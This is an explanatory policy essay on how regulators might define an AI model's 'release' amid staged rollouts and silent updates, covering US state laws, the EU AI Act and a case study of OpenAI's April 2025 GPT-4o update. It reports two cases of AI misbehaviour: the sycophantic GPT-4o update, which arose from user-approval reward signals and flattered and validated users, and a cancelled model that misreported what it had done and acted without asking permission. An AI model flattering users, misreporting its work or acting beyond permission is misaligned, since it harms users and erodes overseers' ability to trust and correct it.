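# Defining a model release for regulation amid silent updates and rolling deployments

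## How AI models reach users, and why timing rules need a definition of release

A product's release usually means the moment a company makes it available to the public, and lawmakers have begun to tie legal duties to that moment for artificial intelligence. Three US states have passed laws that require the developer of a very large AI model to publish a report by the day the model becomes available to others. The European Union's AI Act ties its duties for such models to their placement on the Union market. Timing rules like these require something, such as a wait, a test or a report, before or at the moment of release. They are not simple to apply to most leading AI models, which, unlike books, don't come out on a single day in a fixed form. Developers give people access in stages and keep changing the model afterwards.

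### From the training run to general availability

A model's responses depend on its weights, the numbers learned during training. Most leading commercial models are hosted, meaning the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users never hold a copy of the model and instead send it requests through a chat application or an API, which lets other companies' software exchange requests and responses with the model.

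A developer first pre-trains a model in a large training run, in which the model learns to predict text and other data and picks up most of its general ability. In post-training, the developer trains it further on example conversations, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results, to shape its behaviour and add skills. Engineers save the weights at intervals throughout, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. One project produces many checkpoints, some from earlier or later in the same run and others that share a pre-training run and differ only in their post-training. The product that users know by a single name is one of these checkpoints, plus the surrounding software and a system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model before each conversation.

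Engineers can tell checkpoints apart by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. They can use hashes to check whether two checkpoints are identical, but not to measure how much they differ, since a trivial edit and a complete retraining both produce a new hash. People who reach the model only through an app can't compute its hash because they don't have the file.

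A developer's own staff are normally the first to use a promising checkpoint, and they use it for much more than testing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure does not separate unreleased models from those already on sale, but it suggests how much work a model can do, including work on the next model, before any outsider has access.

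Outside access then widens in steps. In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to a random share of users, perhaps 1%, and compares their reactions with everyone else's. A limited preview opens the model to selected customers or researchers. In a staged rollout, the developer raises the share of users on the new version, say from 5% to 25% and then 100%, and looks for faults at each step. General availability means that any customer in the intended market can use the model. Developers skip stages or change their order, and some models do not reach general availability. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it publicly because, Scientific American reported, the company considered it too good at finding software vulnerabilities.

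A model can also change after general availability. API customers can often choose between a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version, and an alias, which is a name such as "model-latest" that the developer can point to a new version at any time. The same request under the same name then goes to different weights. People who use a chat application are mostly in the same position as customers who use an alias, though they may not know it. A change that the developer does not announce is a silent update. Announced updates can also keep the old name, as OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o did.

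Some developers instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The file then stays the same, anyone can compute its hash, and the publication date is usually on record. This makes a rule that applies before release easier to write than it is for a hosted model, although the developer may have used the same model internally, or sold access to it, for months before publishing the weights. The rule also matters more, because the developer cannot recall copies from other people's machines. The developer of a hosted model can roll back a bad version in an afternoon, but can also introduce one just as quickly.

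### Three kinds of timing rule

A waiting period holds a model back for a fixed time. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, includes a voluntary version. It directs agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Under the order, that section may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of AI models. Much of the bargaining was over the length of the period. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. The end point matters as much as the length, because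 the 30 days end when partners get the model, and the order sets no period between the partners' access and the public's.

Nobody outside the process can track this timeline. The order does not publicly define a covered frontier model, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for lacking outside validation. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August 2026 without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers still have to plan around it, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that they consider whether their release schedules should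 allow for the 30 days.

A report rule lets the developer choose the day but requires a document to go with it. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, so the required lead time can be zero. The largest companies must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. An older California rule requires developers to post documentation on training data before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians. Because the two rules have different triggers, their disclosures can fall due at different stages of the same rollout.

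A minimum interval would require a certain number of days between one release and the next. Its purpose would be to slow the pace of releases, whereas a waiting period delays each model separately. Neither the state laws nor the EU's Act contains a minimum interval.

All of these rules depend on which model is meant, how much it has changed, and who has access to it or uses it. If post-training continues during the 30-day waiting period, the government examines one checkpoint and the partners receive another, so the rule has to identify the model that must wait. It also has to specify how large a change restarts the clock and whose access ends the wait. A report may no longer describe the model behind the alias a month later. The amount of change matters most for a minimum interval between releases. If every small update counts as a release, the developer cannot repair a fault until the interval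 has passed. But a rule that exempts all updates lets the developer deliver a whole new generation as a series of them.

### One model, five possible dates

Suppose a law requires a report 30 days before release. The developer's staff start using a new model on 1 March. On 20 March the developer gives the model to 1% of users in an A/B test, on 1 April it opens a limited preview, and on 15 April it makes the model generally available. On 6 May it points the alias at a later checkpoint without telling anyone.

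| If this counts as release | It happens on | The report is due on |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 1 March | 30 January |
| A/B test with 1% of users | 20 March | 18 February |
| Limited preview | 1 April | 2 March |
| General availability | 15 April | 16 March |
| Unannounced checkpoint swap | 6 May | 6 April |

(In a leap year the due dates in the top two rows fall a day later.)

The deadline moves by 45 days depending on whether "release" means internal use or general availability. A developer that takes it to mean general availability can publish as late as 16 March. By then its staff have worked with the model for two weeks, and users in the A/B test get the model four days after publication instead of thirty. A test on 1% of a service's 500 million users would reach five million people.

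The checkpoint swap requires a second report, in addition to the one for the original model. The second report is due on 6 April, nine days before the original model becomes generally available, and the later checkpoint may not exist yet. A developer could comply only by freezing every update a month ahead. Some legislators might want that, but a developer that discovered a dangerous fault on 5 May would then be unable to fix it on 6 May.

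Whether this calendar complies with a 30-day minimum interval depends just as much on what counts as a release. The checkpoint swap breaks the rule if the interval starts at general availability, 21 days earlier, but not if it starts at the limited preview, 35 days earlier. If the swap is not a release, there is no interval to measure.

### The laws and whom they bind

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. "Placing on the market", roughly the first commercial supply of a model in the EU, triggers these duties.

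The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, explain how the Commission interprets that phrase. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in the same month, sets out ways to meet the Act's duties. According to the Commission, it applies only to providers that choose to adhere to it.

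California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). The law applies to "frontier developers", defined as those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

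Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act has the same thresholds as California's law and covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

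The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same thresholds. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties start only in 2028, including a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit for large developers.

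The three are similar because California's law inspired the other two. All three use nearly identical words to make the report due when a developer "deploys" a model. They also require the report to include "the release date of the frontier model", but none defines a release date. In the example above, the company might have deployed its model on 1 April, or arguably on 20 March, and could still give 15 April as the release date in its report.

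### Slowing releases without slowing research

One reason to delay a release is to leave time for testing. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety tests before they allow its deployment. Another reason is to give defenders a head start. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both a hospital's security team and the people attacking the hospital. The executive order provides for trusted partners to get early access to such models, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

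Neither reason requires anyone to stop training models, which is a much more contested idea. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because some competitors would never agree to one. To people who share his view, or who want AI research to keep producing medicines and scientific advances, delaying release looks like the more realistic demand.

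Whether such a delay spares research depends on what counts as the start of release. If release begins at general availability, the developer can go on using the model, collect reactions from test users and train the successor while the public waits. Research hardly slows, but the rule protects only against harms that arrive through ordinary customers. If release begins with internal use, as it does under some proposed waits, the rule also covers what the model does inside the company, but it slows research directly because staff lose a tool they use to build the next model. A/B tests and previews are hard to classify because they put the model in front of outsiders and also produce data for further training. The three state laws exempt access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, which protects research but gives a company some reason to describe early access as a test.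 A long wait that begins only after internal use also widens the gap between the model that the developer's staff work with and the newest one that the public can examine.

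## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT twice in six days without changing its name, GPT-4o. The first change made the chatbot so sycophantic, or excessively flattering and agreeable, that OpenAI made the second to undo it. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a 2 May post that explains how the company tested the update and why it went ahead. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, differs from OpenAI's account in places.

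### Six days in April

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had already made five major updates to it. The August 2024 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* begins "Bug fixes and performance improvements", and OpenAI admitted there that it could not tell users exactly how the responses differed. The January 2025 update moved the model's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 without changing the model's name.

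Another update followed in late March. OpenAI began rolling out the April update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It later wrote that it had not "proactively" announced this update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. However, on the Friday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin (2025) reported, and the company added a short release note about memory, science problems and "subtle changes" in how the model responded. The update was therefore not strictly silent, but the release note left out the change that mattered.

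Users noticed the model's sycophancy almost at once. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a conversation in which the model called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, saying the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which was quick because it required no retraining. Such an edit has limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman calls ChatGPT 'annoying' as users protest its overly agreeable* (2025) relayed the view of Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, that sycophancy learned in training is in the weights and can't simply be switched off. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, first for free users and then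 for paying ones. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. A rule requiring a 30-day wait before every change of weights would have delayed this step too, unless it exempted rollbacks.

The version OpenAI restored also had problems. Staff called the April update HH and the restored version, its predecessor from late March, GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which include GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further than GG because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. In its own post, OpenAI described GG only as an earlier version with "more balanced responses".

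### How several improvements added up to flattery

OpenAI makes each of these updates through new post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it or whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The model's resulting behavior depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much each one counts.

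The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user), and fresher data. One change added a reward signal computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

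For example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer three points above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the balance two points towards flattery. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores one point higher, so engineers who tested the changes separately would have approved both. When the changes are combined, the flattering answer scores one point higher, and every round of training then makes flattery more common.

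OpenAI has not published the weightings it used, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed, but the company consistently pointed to it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the end of April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and employees gave the Times a similar explanation.

### What the review found

OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch, in four ways.

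OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, on mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those that decided whether a model could launch, even though its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

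The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (invented facts), but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. It checked for help with bioweapons and cyberattacks only in models that might be at the frontier of capability. OpenAI has not reported the April update's scores on the safety evaluations, but the update presumably passed, since the company normally runs its safety checks before the A/B test. A pass would have shown little about the harm from flattery, because flattery harms ordinary users with no bad intentions.

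In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and liked it. Four employees told the Times that HH stood out among the finalists and that users were more likely to come back to it daily. The test probably couldn't have caught the problem, because OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' approval, the same kind of signal the test relied on.

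Only the remaining check worked. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on what they objected to. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The Times was told that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. Either way, OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update, and a week later called this "the wrong call".

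The A/B test also means that people outside OpenAI used the new weights before 24 April. OpenAI has not said when the test began or how many people were in it.

### A minor update for 500 million people

OpenAI publishes system cards, which are reports on a model's safety testing, for what it calls "big new launches". It expected this update to be subtle, so it did not publish one. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the update reached more people than most companies' biggest launches do. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

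The update would not have counted as a new release under a definition based on the product's name, and probably not under one based on the base model, since OpenAI described only new post-training. Comparing hashes of the model files would have revealed the change immediately, but only OpenAI had the files. News outlets disagreed about who had received the new version. Neowin wrote that it was not yet available to developers through the API, while The Decoder wrote that the API alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model.

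Whether the update created a new model in law or substantially modified an old one did not yet matter in practice, because none of the timing rules for such models was in force. Even if one had been, the report it required might well have been accurate but useless here, because frontier laws are mainly about catastrophes. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, to match California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Millions of separate conversations are not a single incident, even if some of them go very badly. OpenAI had also just stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Goldman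 and Kahn (2025), whose *OpenAI updated its safety framework* appeared on 16 April, eight days before the rollout.

By November 2025 the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH can't account for most of these cases, because it was in general use for less than a week. GG became the default again after the rollback, and OpenAI did not introduce a less validating default, GPT-5, until August. The cases are therefore better evidence about GPT-4o after a series of small updates than about HH, the update that made the news.

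### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In the post of 2 May, OpenAI promised several changes that no law required. It would treat problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy to its review, announce updates to the models in ChatGPT "whether 'subtle' or not", and explain their known limitations.

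The best evidence on blocking comes from September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned debut. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was more capable than its predecessors but did worse on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The promise covered behavioural faults like these, and stopping a flagship model over them was expensive. But the decision rested on formal test results, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a routine update because its testers felt uneasy. Outsiders have no way to know whether the company has blocked any small updates.

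OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce updates. Ten days after making it, the company announced a change to GPT-4o's system instructions that was meant to make image generation more reliable. In February, March and May 2026 it announced updates to its Instant models, which answer without a reasoning step. Altman called the February update "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). The March update mainly removed teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". On 29 October 2026 the company announced an update that made GPT-6 less flattering for free users. It said in its note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, that the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change, so from that day people on different plans were using different versions of GPT-6.

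OpenAI has been less reliable about announcing changes to the service around the model. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT accounts with no notice period (Willison, 2025). It restored the model after protests, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. OpenAI eventually gave 15 days. In September 2025 subscribers found that ChatGPT was passing some of their messages to a different model. OpenAI had described such switching earlier that month as a safeguard for "acute distress", but it now covered sensitive and emotional topics in general, and The Decoder reported that users could see the switch only by asking. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI cut the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on some answers. It described the cut in a release note dated 4 February, 25 days later, and admitted that it had changed one of the settings by mistake.

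OpenAI has kept its promise about limitations least well. Two notes from June 2025 have a section on known limitations, but the notes on the 2026 Instant updates and the October GPT-6 update have none. Fuller safety documents still accompany bigger version changes. In December 2025, OpenAI published *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) for GPT-5.2, whereas the Instant updates that kept their old version number got notes of a few sentences. Since OpenAI also chooses the version numbers, it has considerable control over which changes it publicly explains in detail.

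Release notes can't show whether OpenAI announces every update, because they would omit any it didn't disclose. On 6 June 2025, five weeks after the promise, OpenAI posted a note saying it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier, and the release notes have no entry for the deployment. If the monitoring had found nothing, users might never have learned of the change.

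## When a changed model is still the same model

OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o through every update, although each one changed the weights and the April 2025 version behaved quite differently from the original. Whether a timing rule would have applied to that version depends on how the rule defines a new model. A legislator could use the product name, the exact weights, the pre-training run or the level of capability, and these tests often give different results. The European Union has chosen the pre-training run, at least for changes that a developer makes to its own model.

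### Four tests of identity

Anyone can check a product's name, but the developer chooses it and could avoid a second report just by keeping the old one. GPT-4o, for example, kept the same name throughout its updates. Names can also make one model look like two, as when Anthropic sells the same weights as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable with different safeguards.

If identity depends on the exact weights, every GPT-4o update produced a new model. Quantisation would also produce one, because storing the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run changes nearly every number in the file, though it may hardly affect the answers. The test is precise, but a developer that updated its model weekly would release 52 models a year, and only someone with the file can compare its hash with an earlier version's.

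Under the pre-training test, all checkpoints from one large pre-training run count as the same model. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o passes because OpenAI described only new post-training. The January 2025 update is harder to classify because it moved the training data cutoff forward by seven months. OpenAI must have trained on newer data, but it could have done so by extending the old run or starting a new one, and it did not specify which in the release note.

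A capability test depends on what the model can do, regardless of how the developer made it. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed ways to measure the difference between a model and its altered version. Testers could score both models in four cognitive domains and add up the absolute differences, so a gain of three points in one domain and a loss of one in another would make a total difference of four. They could also score how closely the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions agree. A score of 1 means that the models always make the same choices with full confidence, and 0 means that they agree only as often as two unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

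The two measurements can give different results. An upgraded model might repeat its predecessor's answers to easy questions but solve far more of the hard ones, or keep the same scores while getting different questions right. Pacchiardi and colleagues preferred the capability scores because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do. They found no objective point at which a changed model becomes a different one, and left the threshold to policymakers. Flattery would probably not have shown up in such scores. The researchers acknowledged that a model's propensities, and so its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but left measuring propensities to future work.

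GPT-4o changed gradually, but two cases from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 were more drastic. DeepSeek made R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, by post-training V3-Base, the pre-trained model it had already used for its V3 chatbot. In an experiment on the same base, reinforcement learning alone raised the score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek then distilled R1, which means it trained smaller models to imitate it, in this case by training existing models from Alibaba and Meta on worked answers that R1 had written. If models are identified by their pre-training run, the results are versions of Alibaba's and Meta's models, even though the skill that made them interesting came from R1. DeepSeek included both source models in the names, as in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

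| Test | GPT-4o's successive versions | R1, compared with V3 | A distilled model, compared with R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | Same model | New model | New model, with a shared label |
| Exact weights | New model at every update | New model | New model |
| Pre-training run | Same model in April 2025; unclear in January | Same model | New model, but the same as Alibaba's or Meta's original |
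| Capability | Depends on the threshold; flattery probably goes unnoticed | New model | Depends on how well the imitation works |

None of the tests gives a sensible result in every column. The exact-weights test is too sensitive for routine updates, and the pre-training test misses the jump from V3 to R1. A capability test would catch that jump, but someone has to pick the threshold and run the evaluations each time.

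### The EU's lifecycle rule

The AI Act does not specify where one model ends and the next begins. Under Section 2.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which uses a large amount of data to build general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, before and after it reaches the market. The provider's own post-training therefore never creates a new model, however much it improves the old one, so on this reading V3 and R1 are one model.

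The Act defines placing on the market as the *first* making available of a model in the Union. That can happen only once for each model, and under the lifecycle rule a model remains the same model throughout its lifecycle. A duty tied to placing on the market therefore arises once per pre-training run. The imaginary developer from the first section gave outsiders its model in March and April and swapped the checkpoint on 6 May. A 30-day wait tied to placement would have applied before the first supply, and neither the May swap nor one two years later would have restarted it.

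Later checkpoints fall only under continuing duties. The provider must keep its technical documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy throughout the model's lifecycle. If the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also continuously assess and reduce those risks. In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that this may involve more thorough work at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". The Code of Practice adds a duty to update safety reports. A provider could reasonably treat a big update as a key decision, but the guidelines don't define the term or set a waiting period before a new checkpoint goes live.

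An update can bring new duties even when, in EU terms, the model stays the same. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will, and post-training counts towards the total. If pre-training took 9×10^24 operations and a later round of reinforcement learning adds 2×10^24, the total is 1.1×10^25, so the provider must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk.

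The lifecycle rule also lets the Act's transition period cover later versions of a model. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this deadline to a model's whole lifecycle. The European Commission accepts in its FAQ that the period may therefore cover a "release" happening now. A developer could take a model it first sold in July 2025, post-train it for more than a year, and launch the result under a new name in December 2026, eight months before it had to comply.

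### Is the Commission's reason good enough?

The European Commission decided to treat everything from one provider's run as one model "for now", to give companies legal certainty. Its reason is that developers build models iteratively. They distil them, quantise them and merge their weights, and each step can feed into another, so it is hard to say where a model ends. In its answers, the Commission adds that developers often make small changes after launch and sometimes sell a heavily post-trained version under a new name. Because the technology is still poorly understood, the Commission saw no good boundary between relevant and irrelevant changes.

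This is a fair account of the engineering, and the rule has practical advantages. A provider can fix a fault without the repaired model becoming legally new. A large pre-training run also occupies many chips and leaves records, so it would be hard to hide from an inspector who can demand documents.

The untidiness of the engineering is a weaker argument for drawing no line after pre-training, because the Commission does draw one when an outsider modifies the model, and the engineering is no tidier then. The Commission's consultation draft differed less in how it treated original providers and outsiders. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, the final text added that development by the original provider never creates a new model, and made explicit that the compute threshold applies only to others.

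It can also be unclear when a lifecycle starts. A developer can merge weights from two runs, or begin a new run from an old model's weights. Under the guidelines, the provider should then count the compute behind all the weights it used, but they don't specify which lifecycle the result belongs to. They also don't specify whether a small model that a provider distils from its own large model counts as new. Distillation is on the Commission's list of techniques that make models hard to separate, which suggests that the small model continues the large one's lifecycle. But if training the small model takes a large run of its own, it could equally count as a new model.

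The importance of classifying a changed model as new depends on the duties attached. Most of the Act's duties continue for as long as the model does, so failing to classify a changed model as new harms the public less than it might seem. But a waiting period or minimum interval that used the EU's definition would apply only when a model counted as new, so a developer could spend years improving the product of a single training run and have to wait only once.

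The Commission promised to review the guidelines when experience made it necessary, but it does not appear to have revised them in 2026. At the start of May, its page for them offered only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note from the end of July, dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. But it describes the 2025 criteria, so these dates are more likely errors than evidence of a revision. OpenAI was still using the language of the lifecycle rule in September.

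### Who knows where a lifecycle begins

OpenAI uses that language in its training summaries, public documents in which providers must describe the data behind each model. The form has a field for any earlier model that the new one depends on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that the company did not make GPT-5.2 by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model, and that the summary's training data figures also apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. It gives 11 December 2025 as the date of placement on the EU market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) contain the same declaration, with placement dates of 23 April 2026 and 3 September 2026, respectively.

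If the declarations follow the Commission's reading, OpenAI began three separate lifecycles with these models and placed them on the market 133 days apart. GPT-5.2 would therefore count as a new model for EU purposes, even though its name and the title of its system card present it as a minor revision of GPT-5.

The GPT-6 Astra summary also shows how distillation complicates the idea of a fresh start. OpenAI trained that model partly on synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so some of what it learned came from them. This needn't be distillation in the strict sense, since the new model was not a smaller imitation of the old ones. The declaration that it modifies no prior model can still be true of the weights.

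Outsiders have to take the declarations on trust because, as the European Commission concedes, determining whether a release is a new model may require non-public details of the training process. This makes compliance hard to check. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had found 80 training summaries by the autumn of 2026 and listed 46 further models that, on a preliminary analysis, needed a summary and lacked one. The 46 include GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, while GPT-5.6 Luna has its own summary. The product names don't show whether Sol and Terra came from the same training run as GPT-5.5. If they did, the GPT-5.5 summary already covers them. If they had their own run, OpenAI has not done what the Act requires.

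GPT-5 raised the same difficulty a year earlier. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. Open Future, a European digital policy group, complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the brief description of GPT-5's training data did not remotely resemble what the official template requires. That shortfall would be a breach if GPT-5 was a new model, but if it continued a run whose earlier versions were on the market before 2 August, OpenAI had until 2027 to comply.

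The Commission can find out, because its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The prospect of enforcement may already have had some effect. The GPT-5.2 summary is marked as version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model went on sale and three days before enforcement began. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra one day before placing that model on the market.

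### When an outsider changes the model

Most companies that adapt someone else's model do not become providers of a new model under the Act. The Commission reserves that status for companies whose modifications significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it uses compute as the indicator. It presumes that such a company has become the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

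For an original model that took 6×10^25 operations, the cutoff is 2×10^25. Developers often keep the original figure secret. If the outsider can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it, the European Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the threshold for the relevant class of model. That is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

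The fallback makes the line six times lower in this example. An outsider who uses 5×10^24 operations for the modification stays below the line if the original developer has disclosed its figure, and crosses it otherwise. A developer can thus change its customers' legal position by withholding that figure. Even a disclosed figure is approximate, because the guidelines allow a 30% error in estimates. An honest report of 6×10^25 could reflect a true value from 4.2×10^25 to 7.8×10^25, which puts the true line between 1.4×10^25 and 2.6×10^25.

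The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would apply equally to large and small models. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the individual weights) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text that the model learns from). If the modifier doesn't change the model's size, a third of the compute means about a third of the original amount of text. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need about 6 trillion to reach the threshold. DeepSeek used roughly 800,000 examples to give such models R1's style of reasoning. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through the set three times, the total would be 24 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the amount needed. Compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed when the extra training data come from a much stronger model.

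The European Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion now, and calls it "primarily forward-looking". In separate answers about the guidelines, the Commission presents the high threshold as a benefit because most developers who fine-tune models don't take on the providers' duties.

Suppose someone spends 2.5×10^25 operations on further training of the 6×10^25 model. If the model's own provider does the training, the result is still the same model. The provider updates its documentation and risk assessment but does not place a new model on the market. If an outsider does the same training and sells the result, it is a new model with a new provider. The new provider must notify the Commission, which presumes that the model has systemic risk because the original did. The new provider must document only the modification and the data used for it. Even if the two sets of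 weights were identical and had the same hash, only the outsider's version would trigger a duty tied to first placement.

The difference is sensible because the original provider remains responsible for its own changes to the model but can't reasonably foresee how an outsider's heavy modification will change the risks, so someone else has to be responsible for those risks. The rule is a good way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't help decide when the public needs protection from a changed model, because users of the 2.5×10^25 upgrade face the same new abilities whoever added them.

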